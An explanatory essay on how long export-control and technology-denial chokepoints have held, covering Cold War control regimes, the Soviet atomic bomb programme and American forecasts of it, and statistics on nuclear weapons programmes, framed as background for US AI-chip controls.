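# How long technology-denial chokepoints have held: the historical record and AI chips

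## What a technology chokepoint is and how to count the years it held

A technology chokepoint is an item that a country needs, cannot yet make, and can buy only from one or a few suppliers that some government can stop from selling it. Since the 1940s, states have looked for chokepoints to keep rivals from getting the atomic bomb, uranium centrifuges, long-range missiles, jet engines, supercomputers and the machines that print computer chips. Technology denial is the wider practice of using secrecy, export bans or pressure on other suppliers to keep a rival from getting a technology. Its most prominent recent use dates from October 2022, when the US government restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and of the equipment used to make those chips.

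People often use older cases to estimate how many years those restrictions will work. Their numbers differ widely, and much of the difference comes from what each person counts.

### Chokepoints and supplier cartels

The steel in ballpoint pen tips is an everyday example of a chokepoint. For years Chinese pen factories bought it abroad because domestic mills could not make it precisely enough. If the few foreign mills that sold it had stopped, the factories could not have made good pens. Foreign governments had no reason to order this, so the chokepoint existed without any denial. Australian coal, by contrast, is not a chokepoint for China. The political scientist Henry Farrell pointed out in a 2023 interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT that if Australia refused to sell coal to China, Chinese buyers would pay more and find it elsewhere.

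*Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) had already described the mechanism. Global networks of finance and supply tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains by joining the hub that everyone else uses. A state can cut others off from a hub if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the order. Farrell and Newman call this the "chokepoint effect". By their account, the United States and its allies could shut a country out of the international bank-messaging system, but US institutions gave Washington no way to demand that internet companies do the same. Their argument does not cover markets in which many sellers offer the same commodity, and they claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term.

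The word "chokepoint" is widely used but has no agreed definition. Ansgar Baums, in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), complains that two Stanford scholars use "choke point" and "leading position" interchangeably. The complaint is fair, since a firm can lead a market even if its customers could switch to other suppliers within a year. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) ties chokepoint power to switching costs, inventories, and the time needed to qualify a new supplier or build new capacity. Dependence can also be a matter of preference. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied Chinese articles on the chokepoints China faces and found that many Chinese firms bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. Such a firm has never tried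 to do without the import, so nobody will know how long that would take until a ban forces it to try.

When several countries make an item, one government's ban achieves little. Denial then requires a supplier cartel, a group of supplying states that agree to refuse or license the same exports. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two forms. In "allies versus adversaries", friendly states share technology among themselves and withhold it from a common opponent. In "suppliers against seekers", countries that have a dangerous technology, sometimes including mutual enemies, agree on what is safe to sell to countries that lack it. Both forms are vulnerable to foreign availability, where suppliers outside the controls sell an equivalent item.

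### Four supplier groups

Western countries used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to withhold goods from the Soviet bloc and China from 1949 to 1994. It had 17 members by 1991, when the US National Academies published *Finding Common Ground*, and it kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military uses. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that members had to decide unanimously, but no treaty bound them and the committee had no enforcement power.

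The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. It has 48 member governments, including Russia and China, and is the largest export control regime, according to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025). Members control exports of equipment made especially for nuclear use and of ordinary industrial goods that could help a weapons programme. They may export the nuclear equipment only if international inspectors can monitor it. The NSG says that its rules are voluntary and that each government decides on its own licences.

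The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. It now has 35 partners, not including China. They focus on rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The guidelines set a strong presumption against selling these and forbid exporting factories for making them. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding with no legal obligations. Partners promise to consult before selling what another partner has refused to sell, but none can veto another's exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*.

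The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom in 1996 and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), including electronics and computers. It has 42 members, including Russia, and its rules let each member decide for itself whether to sell or refuse. Members amend the lists by consensus, so any one of them can block an addition, as Goswami notes in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*.

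An export-control group such as CoCom can last far longer than the chokepoints on its lists. By one estimate in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, CoCom's embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, then shrank to 170 by August 1954. CoCom lasted 44 years, but that doesn't show how long any particular item stayed out of Soviet reach, so the years have to be counted item by item.

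### Lead, programme time and added delay

Even for a single item, "how long denial held" can mean three things. The lead is the time between the first holder's success and the rival's. Programme time runs from when the rival decides to build the item to when it succeeds. Added delay is how much longer the programme took because of denial.

An invented example shows how much these counts can differ. Country A first makes a machine work in 1960 and produces it dependably from 1963. Country B, under an embargo, decides in 1965 to build its own. It gets one machine working in 1975 and reaches dependable production, in useful numbers and without the denied supplier, in 1985. With free access to foreign parts and advice, it would have reached those two points in 1972 and 1976.

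| Measure | Counted to first demonstration | Counted to dependable production |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 15 years (1960 to 1975) | 22 years (1963 to 1985) |
| Programme time | 10 years (1965 to 1975) | 20 years (1965 to 1985) |
| Added delay | 3 years (1972 to 1975) | 9 years (1976 to 1985) |

A stayed ahead for 22 years and the embargo delayed B by three years, so supporters and critics of the embargo can both cite accurate figures. Part of A's lead had nothing to do with the embargo, because B didn't try to catch up for the first five years.

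Officials tend to describe their aim as keeping a lead. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". For that aim, it hardly matters whether the embargo or the rival's own failings keep the rival behind. But judging whether the embargo was worth imposing requires knowing how much delay it added, which means estimating when the rival would have acquired the technology without it.

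Soviet chipmaking shows how hard it is to separate a country's lag from the delay that export controls added. A 1986 CIA report put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind the American one, according to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. The CIA report called export controls only "possibly" a factor and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. The controls may therefore have caused anywhere from none to a good part of the gap. Access to Western goods did not always help. A 1975 survey found that, years after Xerox had sold 4,000 photocopiers to the Soviet Union, many stood unused while 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand. But the CIA economist James Noren later acknowledged that the agency had struggled to measure what illicit transfers were worth to Moscow, so the CIA's "possibly" may reflect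 thin data as much as a finding.

A ban can also bring a rival's success forward. In a Stimson Center essay, Baums argues that this happened in China. Chipmakers such as SMIC paid little attention to domestic toolmakers while they could buy better foreign machines, and the US controls suddenly gave those toolmakers willing customers. A programme that starts this way may take longer than it would have with open access but still finish earlier, because without the ban it would have started years later or not at all. Whether this has happened in China is disputed, but because it is possible, nobody can assume that added delay is positive.

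### First demonstration or dependable production

In the invented history, the choice of end date changes the programme time by ten years. Gaps that large can occur in practice because making something once is a different task from making it in quantity. A laboratory can use hand-picked parts and throw away most of what it makes, but a factory needs steady suppliers, trained crews and a tolerable reject rate. Much of what its crews need is know-how, which people learn by practice and cannot get from drawings or papers. Gallagher and colleagues expect domestic development to take longer where facilities and expertise are hard to acquire, even if materials are freely available.

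The ballpoint pen is a small example of this. Chinese industry made a technical breakthrough on the tips, but according to the newsletter The Asymmetric, it made little economic sense for steel mills to set up a production line for such a small output, and the breakthrough was of little use to the wider industrial system. The chokepoint ended with that breakthrough if we count to first demonstration, but counting to dependable production would require evidence of a production line.

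The right end date depends on why the rival wants the technology. One successful test gives a state much of the benefit of a nuclear deterrent, but training large AI models takes very large numbers of chips, so one good laboratory chip changes little. Comparing, say, four years to a first bomb with fifteen years to a mass-produced chip would make the chip look harder to copy even if the early stages had taken equally long. The effective start date can also fall after the announcement, because a ban does not immediately hurt a buyer with large stockpiles. Chinese buyers rushed to import US technology before the 2022 controls took effect, according to the Stimson Center essay.

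### Which cases enter the count

Even if every case had one agreed duration, an average of the famous cases would mislead, because they are not a random sample. People remember the denials that ended dramatically, above all with the Soviet atomic bomb, and forget the projects that a state dropped in the second year for lack of parts. Nobody can date the projects that never began. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that denial after the Cold War "slowed but rarely stopped" determined proliferators. That may well be right, but people seldom describe a state that gives up under denial as determined, so part of the result follows from the wording.

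Governments distort the sample in the other direction by choosing which items to control. Before adding an item to their dual-use list, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group ask whether proliferators have sought it and whether controlling it is feasible. American officials preparing CoCom's reviews likewise considered how easily a rival could copy the product or find a substitute. Items that are easy to replace therefore tend to stay off the lists, so the record of listed items probably overstates how long denial would hold for a technology picked at random. Nobody knows which of the two distortions is larger.

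The other main bias comes from chokepoints that still hold, whose minimum duration is all we know. Long-lived chokepoints are more likely to be in this group, so leaving it out makes denial look briefer than it is. For example, suppose that three of five invented chokepoints ended after 4, 10 and 20 years, and the other two still hold after 7 and 30 years. The mean of the three that ended is (4 + 10 + 20) / 3, or 11.3 years. Counting the other two as if they had ended today raises the mean to 71 / 5, or 14.2 years, which is still too low because both will last longer than they have so far.

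Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial closes while some patients are still alive, and they usually use the Kaplan-Meier method to handle it. The method counts each unfinished case for as long as it was observed, then drops it. Each time a case ends, researchers calculate the share of cases under observation that lasted past that point, and multiply it by the shares from all the earlier endings.

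| Year of ending | Cases under observation | Share that got past it | Estimated chance of lasting beyond that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53 |
| 20 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27 |

The case that has held for 7 years so far is counted among the five at year 4 but not at year 10, because nobody yet knows whether it will last that long. The case that has held for 30 years is counted throughout. The median duration is the first point at which the estimated chance of a chokepoint still holding falls to one half or below. That point is year 20, nearly double the 11.3 years from the finished cases alone. The method gives no mean here because the longest case has not ended, so the curve never reaches zero.

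With only five cases, the estimate is fragile. The usual formula for uncertainty gives a range of about 0.05 to 1 for the chance of lasting beyond year 10. Removing the single 30-year case cuts the median from 20 years to 10. Including or excluding one old chokepoint can therefore change the result more than any refinement of the arithmetic.

The method also assumes that a case which drops out of observation had, at that moment, the same prospects as the cases that remain. This can fail when the suppliers lift the ban themselves. CIA analysts attributed the gradual loosening of CoCom's controls up to 1979 to growing Soviet ability to make the items, members' wish to trade during détente, and the spread of suppliers outside the committee. If we are measuring how long the rival took to be able to make an item itself, an item that CoCom released to allow trade is an unfinished case, observed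 up to the date of release. An item that CoCom released because Soviet factories were about to make it anyway is a nearly finished case, and classing it as unfinished would make denial look longer than it was.

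## The atomic bomb: dates, archives and missed forecasts

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months, from its first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. During that time American officials tried to prolong the monopoly and guess when it would end. Since the late 1980s historians have had access to Soviet scientists and, increasingly, Soviet records, so we can compare what the Americans expected with what the Soviets were doing.

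Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964, roughly 7, 15 and 19 years after the first American test. These gaps don't measure how hard the bomb was to copy, because they include time before Britain and China had started trying to build one. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, but the British government did not decide to build its own until January 1947. The Communist government of China did not exist until 1949.

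The 49-month figure measures the time to a first demonstration. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme, the United States had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. William Burr (2009) of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, writes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. If "in quantity" means something like the American stockpile of 1948, the American lead in dependable production was about five years.

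### What the Americans withheld and what got out

More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. A bomb-maker must either separate out the rare uranium-235 or run a reactor that turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. Both routes require large amounts of uranium ore, and hardly anyone had prospected for it before the war because uranium was used mainly as a yellow pigment.

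The United States and Britain therefore tried to buy the ore before anyone else could. They formed the Combined Development Trust in 1944 to do this, according to the Nuclear Museum. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, who also ran the Manhattan Project. Groves reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of output from the countries then producing uranium, in a secret memorandum of 3 December 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*.

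The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, later gave that figure as 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, a broader claim than Groves made. Sweden had 40 per cent of the lower-grade deposits that could soon be worked commercially. Of the poor ores that a country might exploit in ten years or more if it ignored cost, the Trust controlled only 35 per cent, and the rest lay in Russia and Argentina. Groves wrote that total control was impossible, but he thought Russian ore would stay out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

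The Americans also kept German uranium from the Soviets. In 1945 US troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviets were due to occupy, and Groves had American aircraft bomb a uranium metal plant north of Berlin (*David Holloway's Interview*, Nuclear Museum, 2018). Donald Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) dates export restrictions on uranium-processing equipment from April 1946 and attributes them to CoCom, but CoCom did not start work until 1949, so the earliest controls must have had some other basis.

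Information was harder to control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a special category of secrecy for weapons knowledge and ended sharing even with Britain. But the US government had already published the Smyth Report, a history of the Manhattan Project, on 12 August 1945. Groves's staff cleared for publication anything that a well-equipped laboratory could have worked out within a year or two. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin argued that this was a great deal, including which plants to build and the basic order of the processes. Soviet officials had the report translated and circulated it widely.

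Spies supplied what the report left out. In the autumn of 1941 a British agent, John Cairncross, passed Moscow a secret British study that concluded a bomb was feasible. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, later told Moscow that plutonium would not work in the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of material into another down a tube. Plutonium's chain reaction starts too early, so the designer must instead surround a plutonium core with explosives that squeeze it inwards, a method known as implosion. Historians identified a fourth Soviet spy in the project, Seborer, only in 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019), so the record of what leaked may still be incomplete.

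Historians differ about how much detail Moscow received. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that Fuchs and Hall conveyed the basic idea of implosion without scales or formulas. Holloway describes a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Khariton's admission is strong evidence because it takes credit away from him, so Holloway's version seems better supported.

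### What spying saved and what the ore shortage cost

Carnegie Quarterly estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, so intelligence would have saved it two or three years. Burr, citing Holloway's book, puts the saving at a year or two. Nobody can test these counterfactual estimates, but there are good reasons to doubt that the saving was much larger.

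Soviet physicists were already close to the problem. By 1941 Khariton and a colleague had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the same order of magnitude as the British finding that Cairncross passed on. Soviet leaders also made poor use of the intelligence. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap to make Moscow waste money. In a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the physicist Rudolf Peierls noted that Kurchatov could show the intelligence to very few colleagues, and that his teams rechecked the results because they could not be sure that Fuchs was reliable.

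Spies could not supply uranium, and Holloway says that in August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough of it. A search party that included Khariton quickly found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, in the Soviet zone of Germany, and most of the early programme's uranium came from eastern Europe. According to Steury, Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, compared with 50 per cent or more for the high-grade ore that the Americans had nearly cornered.

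Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that official figures for 1951 put more than 600,000 people in the project. About 200,000 of them were mining in eastern Europe and more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union, so roughly half the workforce was finding or mining ore. Some of the miners were prisoners.

In his Carnegie Council talk, Gordin called uranium "the bottleneck" of the Soviet project, and Holloway says uranium supply worried Moscow far more than it had the Manhattan Project. Neither estimates how many years of delay it caused. Kurchatov originally planned to have bombs ready in 1947, so the programme ran about two years behind his schedule. But Holloway thinks Kurchatov was too optimistic, and the programme also had trouble with plutonium production and uranium enrichment. Uranium supply therefore cannot account for the whole delay, and its share is hard to estimate.

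### What forecasters expected

Between 1945 and 1949, many well-informed Americans predicted, publicly or in secret, how long the U.S. atomic monopoly would last. Gordin collected most of the forecasts below, and Steury gives the CIA's early estimate and the British estimate.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955, at peacetime effort | 3 to 6 years late |
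| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | autumn 1945 | spring 1948 | over a year early |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, "more likely the latter" | 11 to 16 years late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | up to 4 years late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | over a year late |
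| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1953 most probable | nearly 4 years late |

People remember Groves's figure of twenty years, but he gave three different ranges in three months. In October 1945, between the two forecasts in the table, he told the House of Representatives that another country might need anywhere from 5 to 20 years. Most of the scientists who had worked under him expected it to take about five or six. Gordin observes that people with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer monopoly, and that the less informed came closer to the truth. Arthur Compton, who had directed a large part of the wartime research, fits this pattern. He guessed in 1948 that Moscow would need until at least 1952 and said that 1970 would not surprise him. There were exceptions, such as Langmuir and Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who both expected the bomb too soon. Vandenberg at first thought two years might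 be enough.

The CIA was responsible for the government's best estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and its estimates got worse. In October 1946 its analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that a bomb could come before 1953. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), its director told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest date that was even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable. Analysts repeated those dates five days before the Soviet test. Burr found that they repeated them again on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it.

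The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, then told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only a few months. That was about right for the agency's earliest possible date, mid-1950, but it had called mid-1953 most probable, and a forecaster who gives both dates can later cite the closer one.

### Why officials expected a longer monopoly

Groves's forecast of the first Soviet bomb was wrong mainly because of his assumptions about uranium ore. He believed he had cornered the supply, but because the monopoly was secret, he could not give it to Congress as a reason for his estimate and had to cite Soviet backwardness instead. Outsiders therefore could not question the assumption that uranium was rare, which proved false once governments started looking for it. Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011) point out in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* that American proposals for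 international control of atomic energy also relied on control of ore, although their designers knew little about Soviet deposits.

The CIA went further and used its ore figures to dismiss better evidence. From December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making highly pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal. Nobody had a non-nuclear use for it in such quantities. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons of the calcium a year. According to Steury, the analysts calculated that this much calcium implied two large plutonium reactors, noted that known Soviet ore could not support such a programme, and concluded that the programme was going badly. They could as easily have concluded that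 their ore figures, which came from pre-war geological surveys, were too low. In 1946 the Soviets were already working deposits in the Urals that no Western analyst knew about.

Steury also blames the analysts for using the American project as a timetable, but he may be too harsh. In June 1947 they assumed that Moscow had at most a small pilot reactor, the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after that, and 31 months from June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts named as the absolute lower limit. But the Soviet experimental reactor had started in December 1946, and 31 months from then gives July 1949, one month before the actual test. The error was therefore almost entirely in the starting date. The close fit is partly luck, because spying had sped up the Soviet project while the ore shortage had slowed it.

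The estimates did not account for the spying. CIA analysts believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project. Groves, who knew more than anyone about the leaks, seems not to have allowed for them either. The CIA also put little effort into forecasting the Soviet bomb. Its analysts wrote roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and devoted none of them to the subject.

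The other large omission was Stalin's ability to disregard cost. Gordin argues that Groves was right about the obstacles, since the uranium shortage and ruined heavy industry did slow the Soviets most. Groves judged that a poor, war-damaged economy could not overcome them under normal conditions. But Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 to spare no expense, and he could divert resources from civilian needs, use forced labour and strip factories from eastern Europe. Groves's own memorandum had mentioned the possibility of ignoring production costs, but he did not treat it as likely.

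Forecasters also rarely specified what they were forecasting. "Having the bomb" could mean a working reactor, a test, a stockpile or a bomber that could reach Chicago. Gordin writes that this vagueness let many of them agree on "five years" while meaning different things, and that they were still predicting "five years" in 1947 and 1949. Forecasts about Chinese chip-printing machines can go wrong in the same way if they do not specify whether they mean one machine or a production line.

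### Leads in other US-Soviet races

One way to judge whether 49 months was long is to look at other weapons that both countries wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), with a table of the months that separated the leader in several technology races from the nearest follower. Dates of first tests and launches give these leads for five of them:

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Lead |
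|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (test) | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb (test) | US, November 1952 | USSR, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile (flight at that range) | USSR, August 1957 | US, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite (launch) | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads (test) | US, August 1968 | USSR, 1973 | about 60 months |

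The five leads, in order, are 4, 9, 15, 49 and 60 months, so the median is 15. The 9-month lead, for the hydrogen bomb, is the weakest entry because it compares two different designs. The American device of November 1952 used an atomic explosion to compress and ignite a separate stage of fusion fuel, and it yielded about 10 megatons. The Soviet device of August 1953 had layers of fusion fuel around an atomic core. It yielded 400 kilotons, and designers could not scale it up indefinitely. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955. Measured to that test, the lead is 37 months, and the median of the five also rises to 37.

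Someone who cares about usable weapons could argue the opposite, that Moscow was ahead by about seven months. The American device of 1952 was the size of a building and used refrigerated liquid fuel, and no aircraft could have carried it. The Americans first tested two-stage weapons that could become practical bombs in the spring of 1954, after the Soviet test of 1953.

The intercontinental missile has a similar problem. Both countries put their first few on duty in or around 1959, so counting to deployment cuts the Soviet lead to months or removes it. If the hydrogen bomb stays at 9 months, this lowers the median from 15 months to 9. With only five cases, one debatable date can move the median from 9 months to 37.

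The table supports two more cautious conclusions. First, the Soviet Union led in two of the five races while under a Western embargo, so the leads depended on which weapons each side had funded, as well as on what either withheld. Stalin, for example, had invested heavily in rockets after the war. Second, secrecy alone probably delayed rivals less than the atomic case suggests. Peierls reports that Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb turned out to be misleading, and Holloway found no sign of later leaks. The Soviets had to work out the two-stage design themselves, yet they were only about three years behind. They took 69 months from Stalin's decrees of February 1950 to their two-stage test, compared with 33 months from Truman's announcement to the American one.

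### What paired dates cannot show

None of these figures measures added delay. For the atomic bomb, even the length of the programme depends on the start date chosen. Moscow set up a small research project in September 1942, nearly seven years before its test. It made this a crash programme only after Hiroshima. That programme began on 20 August 1945 and took 48 months. Gordin counts about 42 months for the Manhattan Project and notes that no country has since built a bomb faster. So the Soviet Union, though ruined by war and working with poor ore, took about six months longer than the fastest programme on record.

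Those six months can't be taken as the effect of denial. The Soviets knew from the start that a bomb could work, and they had Fuchs's description of one. With plentiful ore as well, they might have finished well inside 42 months, which would mean denial delayed them by more than six. But a country that had lost some 26 million people might have taken four years even with all the ore it wanted. The only figure from inside the project is Kurchatov's, that 100 tons of captured uranium oxide saved a year on the first reactor. Taken at face value, it suggests that the ore shortage could delay a single step by a year or more, but not that it accounted for most of the four years.

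The comparison is also limited because it covers only two superpowers. The Soviet Union got round the ore monopoly because its army occupied the German side of the Erzgebirge and because it could put hundreds of thousands of people to work mining. Few states could do either. Groves's remark about disregarding costs might have described a real barrier for a smaller country. Finding out how long denial held against ordinary states requires counting all nuclear programmes, including those that never produced a bomb.

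## Nuclear weapons programmes before and after supplier controls

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans listed every serious attempt to build a nuclear bomb. Every country that began before 1970 succeeded. Most of those that began later failed, and the few that succeeded took more than twice as long on average. The main nuclear exporters began to coordinate their restrictions in the early 1970s, but Hymans credits those restrictions with only part of the change.

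### Seventeen projects

Hymans counts only "dedicated" projects, which followed a clear decision by a country's top leaders to produce the bomb. He leaves out countries that merely explored the idea, such as Sweden and Switzerland in the 1950s and 1960s and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s. He times each successful project from the leaders' decision to the first successful test or, if the country did not test, to when working weapons entered service. He counts failed projects as ending when the leaders gave up.

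| Country | Start | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | success |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | success |
| Britain | 1946 | 6 | success |
| France | 1954 | 6 | success |
| China | 1955 | 9 | success |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | success |
| India | 1964 | 10 | success |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | success |
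| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | success |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | success |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 by 2011 | undecided |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | abandoned |

The seven nuclear weapons projects begun before 1970 took 7.6 years on average (Hymans gives about seven). Three of the ten begun since then succeeded, taking about 17 years on average.

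The fall in the success rate is unlikely to be chance. If the ten successes had been spread at random among the seventeen projects, there would have been a less than 1 per cent chance that all seven of the earliest projects succeeded. Hymans knew the results when he chose 1970 as the dividing year, which makes the difference look larger. But the success rate still falls if we divide the list at 1974, the year of the Indian test that led to the NSG. Eight of the ten projects before that point succeeded, compared with two of the seven after it.

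The evidence that programmes took longer is much weaker because it comes from three countries. South Africa took five years, less time than five of the seven early projects. Without North Korea, the average for the later successes drops from 17 years to 11.5.

The length of a programme also depends on which event counts as success. Hymans dismisses North Korea's 2006 attempt as a failure and counts its 2009 test instead, which adds three years. The choice matters even more for Pakistan. Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, dates Pakistan's decision to 1972, a "cold" test (of a device without weapons-grade material in its core) to 1986, a bomb that aircraft could deliver to 1989, and the first nuclear explosions to 1998. Pakistan therefore took 14, 17 or 26 years, depending on the end point.

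Averaging only the successes also leaves out Libya, which tried for 33 years without getting a bomb. The Kaplan-Meier method, which counts an unfinished case for as long as it lasted, gives a median of 6 years for projects begun before 1970 and 29 years for those begun since. In the later group, South Africa's success at year 5 leaves 9/10 of projects without a bomb. Pakistan's was one of four projects that lasted at least 18 years, so its success cuts that share to 0.9 × 3/4, or 0.68. By year 29 only North Korea and Libya remained, so North Korea's success halves the share to 0.34.

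Hymans thinks leaders usually lose interest because a project is going badly. If he is right, the abandoned projects had worse prospects than those that continued, and 29 years is an underestimate.

His choice of countries matters less. He started from a list by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, removed Argentina because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project, and upgraded Yugoslavia from exploring the bomb to pursuing it. Reversing both changes would replace one failure, Yugoslavia, with another, Argentina, and leave the totals unchanged. He concedes that the data are "hardly unimpeachable", but says that other lists of dedicated projects show the same trends.

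### Iran since the count

Iran was the only undecided case when Hymans wrote *Botching the Bomb* (2012). According to Hymans, most official US and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted an Iranian bomb by 2000, and officials then moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015. Like the American forecasters of the 1940s, they kept predicting a bomb a few years away, but this time their predictions were too early.

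Those dates have all passed. The Arms Control Association, in a commentary after US and Israeli attacks on Iran, argues that further attacks would strengthen the case inside Iran for building nuclear weapons, so it evidently does not think that Iran has them. Counted from Hymans's start date, Iran's project would be 41 years old in 2026. Using that figure leaves the later group's median at 29 years. If Iran built a bomb in 2026, the average for the later successes would rise from 17 to 23 years.

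The Iranian entry could also end in 2003, since US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in that year. Iran would then count as a project abandoned after 18 years, and the median would still be 29.

### When the controls became serious

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970. Its members promised not to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing or producing it, to countries without nuclear weapons unless the material came under international safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen states that supplied or could supply nuclear material and equipment held informal meetings in Vienna, chaired by Claude Zangger of Switzerland, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026). The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) followed, and its founders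 included nearly every state that could build nuclear weapons from scratch, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2017). The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in running it throughout the Cold War.

After supplier controls began in the mid-1970s, a country that wanted a bomb could still buy foreign equipment from many places. Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* describes two large gaps in the early Nuclear Suppliers Group rules. A few members, such as Canada and the United States, sold only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear sites. Most members did not require this, so Argentina and Brazil could give lucrative contracts to less demanding sellers. Most members also had no controls on dual-use goods, and Iraq and Pakistan obtained important items from European and other industrial states.

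Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that inspectors and Western intelligence services did not know about Iraq's large weapons project until the 1991 Gulf War. Suppliers expanded their control lists and began to enforce them seriously only in the 1990s.

This timing is the best argument against crediting the controls with the slowdown. Six of the ten later projects had ended by 1991, four of them in failure, while export controls were still weak. Only Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria were still trying, or had yet to start, when the rules tightened.

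Weak controls can still cause some delay. They might also have had more effect after 1970 than the same controls would have had before, because the later projects were mostly in developing countries that needed more from abroad. The strict NSG controls of the 1990s came too late to have caused the early failures, but the group's weaker earlier controls could have.

### Politicians and scientists

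Hymans blames political interference. In his account, a bomb project needs thousands of scientists and engineers who can report bad news and settle technical questions on technical grounds. Most developed states have what the sociologist Max Weber called legal-rational institutions, which discourage leaders from overruling experts. Many developing states have "neopatrimonial" institutions, where power is personal and officials expect the leader to intervene. A leader who badly wants the bomb interferes more, which slows the project.

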